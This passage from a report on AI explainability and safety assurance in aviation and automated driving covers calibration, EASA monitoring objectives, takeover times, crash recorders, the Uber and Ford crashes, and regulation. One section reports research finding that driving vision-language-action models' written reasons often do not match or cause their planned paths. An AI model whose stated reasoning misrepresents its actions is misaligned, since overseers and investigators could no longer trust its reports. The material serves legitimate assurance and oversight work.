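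A component is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 95%, about 950 of them should be right. If the outputs are independent, chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 7, so any result between roughly 936 and 964 would be unremarkable. If only 900 were right, the detector would be overconfident, and an operator who relied on its stated confidence would face 100 errors instead of the expected 50.

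Confidence scores can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in difficult conditions. Suppose a detector reports 95% confidence for each of 1,000 outputs. It is right on 873 of the 900 outputs from daylight and 77 of the 100 from dusk. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a driver at dusk sees "95%" while the detector is wrong almost a quarter of the time. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for each important condition in the operating domain.

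A calibrated confidence figure can be useless. A detector that is right 95% of the time could attach "95%" to every output and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would not know which outputs to doubt. The assessor should also check how well the confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray study, for example, many of the more confident findings were still wrong.

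### Monitoring inputs and outputs

Confidence figures are least reliable for inputs unlike the training data, so EASA also wants the system to check that its inputs stay within the operating domain, in both range and distribution (EXP-05). If a single image is too dark for the permitted range, the system can warn the driver immediately. But if a car drives mostly at dusk, every image may be within the range while the mixture differs from what the developers assumed. The system needs many images to detect this, so the warning is more useful to the developers than to the driver. Valentin and colleagues' landing-system detector also checks single images, by looking for the internal features the network relies on.

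Under EXP-06, the system should check that its outputs stay within specified performance limits. This is difficult because nobody knows the correct outputs while the car is moving. Developers can only look for signs of error, such as a pedestrian who vanishes between two images or a radar echo with no matching detection. EXP-07 adds a check that confidence stays within a specified level.

Each of these checks needs an alarm threshold, and even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is outside the operating domain, and the monitor flags 99% of those images but also 1% of the normal ones. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 999, so only 9% of its alarms are genuine. At SMIRK's rate of ten images a second, the driver would get a false alarm about every ten seconds and would soon ignore every alarm, including the genuine ones. Developers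 could require five flagged images in a row before alerting the driver, but this leaves up to half a second less to respond.

EASA lists these monitoring objectives with those for engineers and investigators, and wants the results recorded for later analysis. Two further objectives connect this monitoring to users. Under EXP-18, training should cover what to do when a monitor reports a problem. Under EXP-19, users should be told about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the situation.

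### What aviation users should be told

How much explanation a user needs depends on how the work is divided between the person and the AI. EASA distinguishes six levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives, for example by highlighting nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing cockpit rules |
| 1B | Helps a person decide, for example by suggesting a diversion | Enough to support the decision |
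| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks, for example preparing the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on its actions |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal, for example as a virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Operates independently while a person can override it | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B | Operates with no user | None during operation |

From level 1B upwards, developers should decide for each relevant output whether the user needs an explanation (EXP-10). Any explanation should be clear (EXP-11) and let the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). It might include the system's goal, the data sources it used or the weight it gave to each factor.

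An explanation's level of detail (EXP-13) and timing (EXP-15) should suit the situation. If an AI can lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know before it does, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Users should be able to ask for more detail (EXP-16). They can also learn in training how the system works, so that they can interpret its behaviour without an explanation at the time.

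EASA's guidance suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more. Following this suggestion could make over-reliance worse, because a pilot who trusts a system too much has the greatest need to see evidence against its output. Varying the detail with the risk and the time available would be safer than varying it with the user's trust.

Unlike EXP-01 to EXP-03, EXP-17 requires developers to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA does not suggest how to show that it is. Developers could reasonably start with the tests that use planted faults and random weights.

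The June 2026 draft of Issue 03 extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Explaining the situation to this person is hard because they may know nothing about it before the alert arrives. In delegated oversight, an independent system takes over monitoring from the human, and the assessor has to understand that system instead. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

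### Whether people can understand in time

In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

A driver taking back control from an automated system may have almost no time for an explanation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on takeovers, cites a study of 1,143 cases in vehicles from four manufacturers. The mean time to take over ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. At 70 km/h, a car covers 16 metres in the shorter time and 60 metres in the longer one. Many drivers took longer than these averages, and older drivers typically do, according to the review. Reading a ten-word sentence takes about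 two and a half seconds, during which a car at the same speed travels nearly 50 metres. A driver who has to brake immediately therefore needs a signal to brake first and can get the explanation afterwards.

Operators can also take control before they understand the problem. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the pilots needed minutes to work out how to stop MCAS. An assessor should therefore ask how long it takes to take control and how long it takes to understand the problem, and ask for evidence about what people do after they take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study, assesses takeovers using reaction time, the driver's own view and objective measures of quality. Simulator results need checking on the road, because the review found that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those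 in simulators.

An explanation may also make an operator more willing to accept an output whether or not it is right. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose an AI gives a clinician 100 diagnoses, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and that rejecting a diagnosis leads to the opposite answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
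| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 86 | 90 |

The explanations improve the clinician's overall accuracy, but the clinician now misses eight of the AI's errors instead of four. If the safety case relies on the clinician to catch those errors, the explanations have weakened the safeguard. The developers should report results separately for the AI's correct and incorrect outputs, and the assessor should look mainly at the results for the incorrect ones.

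The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues are only a rough guide to what operators would do, because the participants were judging dog-breed classifiers, not flying aircraft. Any study with operators should include a group that receives no explanations, since a bad explanation can be worse than no explanation.

In an automated car, such a study could test ordinary drivers who are busy with something else when the alert comes. One group would get only the alert, another the alert with a confidence figure, and a third the alert with a reason. Some of the reasons should be wrong but convincing, since drivers will eventually get reasons like that on the road.

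### A heat map for air traffic control

Air traffic controllers usually have more time than drivers, and they may need to know why a system recommends one heading instead of another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) simulates a simple version of this task. One aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide and has to avoid a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, a neural network scores three actions (turn left by 5°, turn right by 5° or fly straight), and the system picks the one with the highest score.

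To explain the network's choice, Mehmeti and colleagues calculated how sensitive the highest score was to each of the six inputs, such as the aircraft's heading and the position of the no-fly zone. The zone's coordinates mattered most when the aircraft was near it, and the distance to the target mattered most near the end of the flight. They conclude that the network shifts from avoiding the zone to reaching the target.

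A controller might find this convincing, but the calculation does not explain why the system chose left over right. If an input raises all three scores equally, it has no effect on the choice, yet the map can show it as important. An explanation based on the difference between the left and right scores would be better. The setup also includes only one zone, in a fixed position. If the zone never moved during training, the network could not learn what a different position would mean, so its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates is of little use to the controller. No controllers took part, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed either problem.

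### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some vision-language-action models for driving take in camera images and generate a reason in text, such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", before they output the car's trajectory for the next few seconds. Passengers and investigators can follow this text much more easily than a heat map.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia model that learned from examples linking something visible in the scene to a driving decision. The path planner receives the model's written reasons as one of its inputs. The whole calculation takes 99 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle. After this initial training, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its reasons and actions agreed, and reports that this improved their consistency by 37%. That figure does not show how often they agree, since a rise from 50% to 69% or from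 70% to 96% would be an improvement of about 37%.

Agreement also does not show that the reason caused the action. Both might come directly from the same images, in which case the car would have braked whatever the text said. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training driving models on about 50,000 examples, with and without different kinds of information. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned paths, while leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation goal made them much worse. A model with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as one with everything, which suggests that it mostly continued what the car was already doing.

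These were different models, however, so the comparison does not show whether a particular model uses the reason it writes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that directly. They kept the images the same, changed the text inside four finished models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, because any change of wording can move the path slightly. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. In a separate test, they checked whether the car went to the side named in its own unedited reason. Three of the models ran on the same set of driving scenes:

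| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path matched stated left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Almost none | 71 of 155 scenes |

*Effects are percentages of the average change in the path when the cameras are blanked out.*

AutoVLA's path usually matched the decision in its text, but deleting the text changed the path more than changing the decision did. Its stated reasons may therefore describe its actions without doing much to cause them. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the reasons and the actions. For the fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

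The Alpamayo models responded more to the meaning of the text, but their stated direction predicted where the car went no better than chance. This measure may understate their accuracy, because Manalu and colleagues used the side on which the path ended, and a car that moves slightly left around a parked truck on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. Some of the apparent contradictions could therefore be correct manoeuvres. The result for Alpamayo-R1 also does not test Nvidia's 37% improvement, because Manalu and colleagues describe the version they used as trained without reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5 did have that training, but it did no better on direction.

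A weak response to edited text can be the safe behavior. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone changes the model's stated reason to "the road is clear", the car should still brake. A model that followed the false text would be more dangerous, even though its explanation would be more faithful.

Changing the scene avoids this conflict. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer included the erased object, but the new path did not always match the new reason. The researchers do not report how often the two failed to match.

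*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) did the opposite, adding hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 driving scenes. A separate AI model judged the responses, and one of the researchers also works at Nvidia. Alpamayo-1.5 gave a suitable reason in 16.9% of the scenes and planned a suitable path in 15.4%, but the two were consistent with each other in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. In one case its explanation was that it would yield to a cyclist, but it steered without slowing down. The hazards were artificial, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as a measure of driving ability.

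They also trained their own driving model with the help of Pinocchio, a second model that checks whether the scene, the reason, the decision and the path agree. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all four agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a version trained mainly to predict accurate paths. In the hazard test, their model gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of scenes, or about five scenes against Alpamayo's three, which is too small a difference to show much. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a model can produce perfectly consistent text and still calculate its path without using the text.

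The text can still be useful as a check. If the text describes the car slowing down but the planned speed rises, a short conventional program can detect the contradiction and trigger a fallback. Nvidia mentions runtime cross-checks as a possible benefit of written reasoning. This program would have caught the cyclist case, but it would miss a stated reason that fits the planned path and had no influence on it. If tests show that the text accurately predicts what the car will do, an assessor could accept it for that purpose without accepting it as evidence of why the car does it.

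## Recording and explaining accidents

A driving model's written reasons can help an accident investigator only if the car stored them. Other explanations also depend on records. For example, to find out why a network missed a pedestrian, investigators need the images it received and the version of the network that processed them.

### What investigators need

After a crash involving a car with a system like SMIRK, investigators would want the camera images and radar readings, the boxes the network drew, its confidence scores, the second network's output and any command to brake. These records would show which step failed. If the network drew a box around the pedestrian and a hand-written rule then rejected it, investigators could explain the failure without having to explain the network.

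If the network drew no box, its internal states (the numbers it calculates between input and output) would matter. A recorder does not have to store all of them, because investigators with the exact images and the exact model can run the network again, read its internal states and apply any explanation method. Compressed video may not be good enough, because small changes to an image can alter the output. The recorder also has to keep whatever the system carries over from one moment to the next, such as an object's earlier positions. At SMIRK's ten images a second, the last 30 seconds would be only 300 images.

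Recorders should also store alerts and the operator's actions, because people's accounts can be wrong. In June 2026 a Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, as Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In July nobody yet knew why he had pressed it, according to Campbell (2026) in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

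### Three uses of recorded data in aviation

EASA covers recording in two objectives. Under EXP-08, the recorded data should include the results of the checks on inputs, outputs and confidence, so that investigators can see whether a monitor raised an alarm. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain after operation how the system behaved and interacted with its user.

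The data have three uses. An airline can monitor whether its crews are using the system safely, as part of the flight data monitoring that many operators of large aeroplanes already do. The developer can look for unexpected behaviour across all the aircraft in service, including inputs that gradually drift away from the conditions the developer assumed. Official investigators can reconstruct the events before an accident to prevent another one rather than to assign blame.

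For the first two uses, EASA wants enough data to identify each deviation from expected behaviour, when it happened and how severe it was, and to follow trends over long periods. These uses do not require a crash-protected recorder, but accident investigation does if the system is on board an aircraft, and the memory must keep its data for a long time without power. Investigators also need to know when cooperation between the user and the system broke down, which may require recording voices or images of the user's workstation. The applicant should supply the tools and documentation needed to convert the stored data into a form people can read.

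For accident investigations, EASA asks for the sequence of inputs and outputs but does not explicitly mention internal states or the model version. Developers should record at least the version.

### Car recorders and the ethical black box

An aircraft's flight data recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, whereas a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Some car recorders keep even less. A car recorder typically stores data such as speed, steering and pedal positions, which can show whether a driver pressed the accelerator but not what the driving software detected.

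In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed a more ambitious recorder for robots, called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as also recording the internal states of the part of the robot that makes ethical decisions, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is realistic if the robot follows written rules, but if a neural network makes the decision, the investigator would still have to interpret the recorded states to explain it.

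In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for recording sensor data, motor commands and control decisions. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) adds the operator's behaviour and a time and location for every record. Developers still have to decide which data to keep, how often to sample them, how long to store them and how to protect privacy.

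In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried the idea in a role play where volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot and other volunteers investigated it. The investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, compared their accounts with the recorded data, and tried to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. This tested the procedure, but not whether the recorded data would be enough to explain a neural network's mistake.

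### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the system's log, published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her first, and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

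| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
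| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

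Two design rules then kept the car from braking hard. If avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second, the system suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

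The operator looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show.

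The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. It had arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but its software did not allow for a pedestrian intending to do so.

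### Where the findings came from

Investigators reached these findings without explaining a neural network:

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The classification kept changing and the predicted paths were wrong | The driving system's log |
| The system ignored earlier positions after each change | Uber's account of the design |
| Two rules prevented hard braking | Uber's account of the design, with the log for the timing |
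| The operator was not watching the road | Cabin video, phone and streaming records, tablet data |
| Uber managed safety poorly | Company policies and records, interviews |

Written design rules and company decisions accounted for much of what went wrong, as in the 737 MAX investigation. An assessor could have found these rules before the crash by asking what happens when a classification changes or when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

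The evidence does not fully explain why the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB's reason is that the design did not allow for people crossing where there was no crosswalk. That explains why the system would not expect a pedestrian to cross there, but not why it labelled her wrongly. By the NTSB's description, the system could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could even predict that they would cross if it classified them consistently.

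Investigators could have tried to explain the classifier's errors by rerunning it on the recorded data with the bicycle removed, or by searching any training data for people pushing bicycles. The results might have helped Uber correct the classifier, but they would hardly have changed the main findings, because the NTSB considered misclassification a foreseeable limitation that Uber should have managed with additional safeguards.

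### Would it have happened anyway?

To decide what caused an accident, investigators often ask whether the harm would have occurred if one element had behaved differently and everything else had stayed the same. If the answer is no, that element is a counterfactual cause, which lawyers call a "but for" cause.

The operator's inattention passes this test. NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and NTSB calculates that it would have stopped in time if full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds. That limit looks cautious, because at the braking rate NTSB used, the car needed about 22 metres to stop and had 74, which leaves about 2.6 seconds to begin braking.

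However, the answer depends on who replaces her in the imagined case. A perfectly attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but an ordinary one might not have, since people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 of its operators had broken its phone policy, though it seldom checked. Even if her inattention was a cause, a different operator would not necessarily have made the system safe.

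The suppressed braking is harder to judge. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the system still could not have avoided the collision within its braking limits, so the second rule would have applied and the car would have slowed only gently. If Uber had removed only the second rule, the delay would have held back the brakes until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to matter. Removing either rule alone seems to make little difference, because the other would still have prevented hard braking.

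Investigators can avoid this mistake by removing both rules together. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With the limit on how quickly braking could increase still in place, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63. If the system could also have applied maximum braking at once, the speed would have been about 28 km/h. These rough estimates, based on the logged speeds, ignore the time that brakes take to respond. They suggest that the rules affected the severity of the impact more than whether it happened. An investigator who asked only whether the car would still have hit her would miss this difference, even though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at 28 km/h than at 63. Uber later removed both rules and quadrupled the rate at which braking was allowed to increase.

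Several elements can pass the test at once. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the crash, and neither factor makes the other less important.

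Uber ran a simulation in which software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But the new software differed from the old in several ways, so the result does not show which change mattered. To find out, engineers would have to run the old software with one change at a time, such as keeping the earlier positions. They could replay the recorded sensor data until the simulated car behaved differently from the real one. After that, the recorded images would no longer match the simulated car's position, so they would need a simulator.

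### Two crashes in hands-free mode

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two accidents involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Systems of this kind usually use neural networks to recognise vehicles in camera images. In February 2024, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h in San Antonio hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane, killing its driver. Eight days later, another Ford hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 117 km/h, killing both drivers. In both accidents, neither the Ford's driver nor the software braked.

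In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the software's detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have stopped it from saving the data. Investigators therefore could not establish whether the camera or radar had detected the stopped car, how confident the system was, or whether the collision warning had sounded. Data from other modules showed that the car had not requested emergency braking. But the system brakes only when it is highly confident, so a low-confidence detection would have left the same record as no detection. An assessor should ask whether a recorder can finish saving its data after the power fails, as well as whether it can preserve data it has already saved.

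The Philadelphia module did work. It recorded no vehicle ahead from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, although an image from one second before impact shows a car about 30 metres away. The system registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but investigators could not tell whether the driver received it, because the module does not record whether the car carried out the request.

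Even this log is easy to misread, because the vehicle type defaults to "moving" when no vehicle is recorded. Investigators also depended on Ford to decrypt the data.

The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. Ford said it would not expect such systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary car at high speed at night. That is a reasonable general explanation, but it does not establish why the software missed this particular car until the last moment. The module stored only one image a second, at 120 by 160 pixels, which is too little to reproduce what the software did.

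Design information explained another part of the failure. Above 105 km/h, Ford's cruise control deliberately ignores vehicles it has never detected moving, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Both cars were going faster than that, so even a confident detection of a stopped vehicle would not have made the cruise control slow down. Because the system was designed this way, the failure fits Ford's reply that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026).

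The NTSB recommended that the US road-safety regulator require new cars with partial automation to record data about the automation, such as whether it was available and engaged, which alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. This data would help establish who or what was driving. To explain why the software missed a stopped car, investigators would also need sensor data detailed enough to run the same version of the software on it again.

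## What regulators require in each sector

The NTSB can recommend that cars record data about their automation, but only a law or a regulator's order can make companies do it. As of December 2026, binding rules mostly concern evidence that a whole system is safe, or data about how it behaves in use. Few regulators require an explanation of the model itself. The most detailed requirements for such explanations are in European aviation, and most of them are still guidance or proposals.

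### European aviation

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which contains objectives EXP-01 to EXP-19, is guidance, but it can bind a particular company when EASA bases project-specific requirements on it, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes. The agency can impose special conditions on a design that the existing rules do not cover, and use certification review items to settle how the applicant will meet them. EASA had done this for several companies by 2025.

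EASA's requirements depend partly on the AI's level, which ranges from 0 to 3. At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without interacting with an end user or influencing a decision, so nobody needs an explanation during operation. Levels 1, 2 and 3 cover assistance, cooperation and advanced automation. EASA divides each of these into A and B levels, which determine what users should be told.

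The level describes how much authority the AI has, not how dangerous its errors are. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes safety impact as an additional criterion for setting assurance requirements. An assistant that only suggests a landing speed could therefore need stricter assurance than a system that carries out a harmless task by itself.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to Ryan. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to each area of aviation. EASA lists rules that this work may affect, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air taxis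 and aerodromes. NPA 2025-07 is not binding until EASA and the European Commission finish this process.

Issue 03 is the last concept paper that EASA planned under its current AI roadmap. Its June 2026 draft covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, which the proposed rules do not. A developer of a pilotless aircraft controlled by a learned component therefore has only draft, non-binding guidance to work from.

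European and American standards bodies are jointly writing an industry standard that could fill part of the gap. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and regulators from both sides take part. If both accept it, developers could follow a single process, as they already do with DO-178C for ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target of December. That version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two most demanding levels, A and B.

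### American aviation

The US has no equivalent of EASA's explainability objectives. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from the existing rules, which require a company to show that a system performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure is acceptable. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for models that stay fixed after training, but admits that its methods for checking compliance are inadequate because they rely on a designer being able to explain every aspect of the design. The roadmap lists explainability as a subject for research.

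For now, the FAA agrees with each company separately on the evidence, in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, in which a Collins Aerospace function recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because the pilot makes the decision and the software needs only level D. The company described the network's design, its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

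This case was also easy because engineers can presumably run the original algorithm to find out what the network should have recommended. The developers of a pedestrian detector have no such algorithm, so the Collins approval is weak evidence of what the FAA would accept for a camera system.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed the properties that it wants companies to measure in a trained model:

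- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- the error to expect on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much the output changes when an input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

None of these requires an account of why the model gives an output, but some of the same tests would help provide one. The test without shadows, for example, measures how the output responds to a change in the input. The FAA is also concerned that the draft industry standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one.

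Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, interpret the roadmap as requiring that AI decisions be traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The roadmap's wording is weaker, since it acknowledges that ordinary traceability fails for learned models and calls for new methods to replace it.

The two agencies also differ on how users should think about the AI. EASA's guidance allows for a virtual co-pilot, but the FAA insists that AI cannot be one. It holds that safety depends on pilots understanding that they cannot reason or negotiate with AI as they would with a person. The agency worries that human-like language obscures who is responsible and leads pilots to expect human-like failures. An explanation written as if by a colleague might therefore fit EASA's guidance but concern the FAA. A plain display of the data and limits behind a recommendation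 would be easier to defend to both.

EASA and the FAA also differ on ethics. EASA includes ethics in its proposals, and Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* connect the agency's ethics objectives to the EU AI Act. The FAA considers ethics only where it affects safety, and gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health but works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

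The FAA planned to draft a general policy on AI in aircraft certification in late 2024 and to publish position papers on specific uses in early 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) still directs companies planning to use machine learning to contact FAA policy staff, and warns that they may need an issue paper. The roadmap estimated in 2024 that internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. Models that continue to learn in service would take longer.

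Without such agreement, a company may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make some useful systems too expensive to certify. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the problem is real because a document written to meet EXP-02 has no corresponding FAA objective.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law in Great Britain, but the government is still writing many of the rules needed to apply it. The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide this decision. The government published a draft in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), and Parliament has to approve the final version.

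The ten draft principles concern how a vehicle drives. For example, it should obey traffic law, respond to hazards, behave predictably and operate autonomously only within the limits it was designed for. The Act requires the principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government considered whether explainability and cyber resilience should each be a separate principle and decided that neither needed to be.

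This makes some sense, since an examiner can watch how a car passes a cyclist but cannot see whether anyone could explain the car's behaviour. But the government must then make clear where else in the approval process an assessor can demand an explanation. The trade association techUK supports the narrow statement but wants a public guide to where the wider framework deals with each major concern (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

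Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft statement also does not expressly cover data collection or monitoring. The Act deals with these separately. The government can require companies to collect and share information, and must assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. A company can also commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false safety information, which gives its managers a strong reason to check an explanation before they submit it.

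Many details will come in a further consultation on the wider framework, which techUK expects around the turn of the year. Insurers want it to settle who can see a vehicle's data, because they need to know whether the person or the software was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that wider deployment is expected from 2027.

Driverless services that resemble taxis also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which may need a different kind of explanation. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and how vehicles interact with the emergency services. To judge the last of these, an official needs to know what a car will do when a firefighter waves it back, which a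 heat map would not show.

### UN rules and American duties

The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, come closer to requiring a safety case. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life and show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Its tests, including simulations, must meet credibility standards, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor and report performance, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

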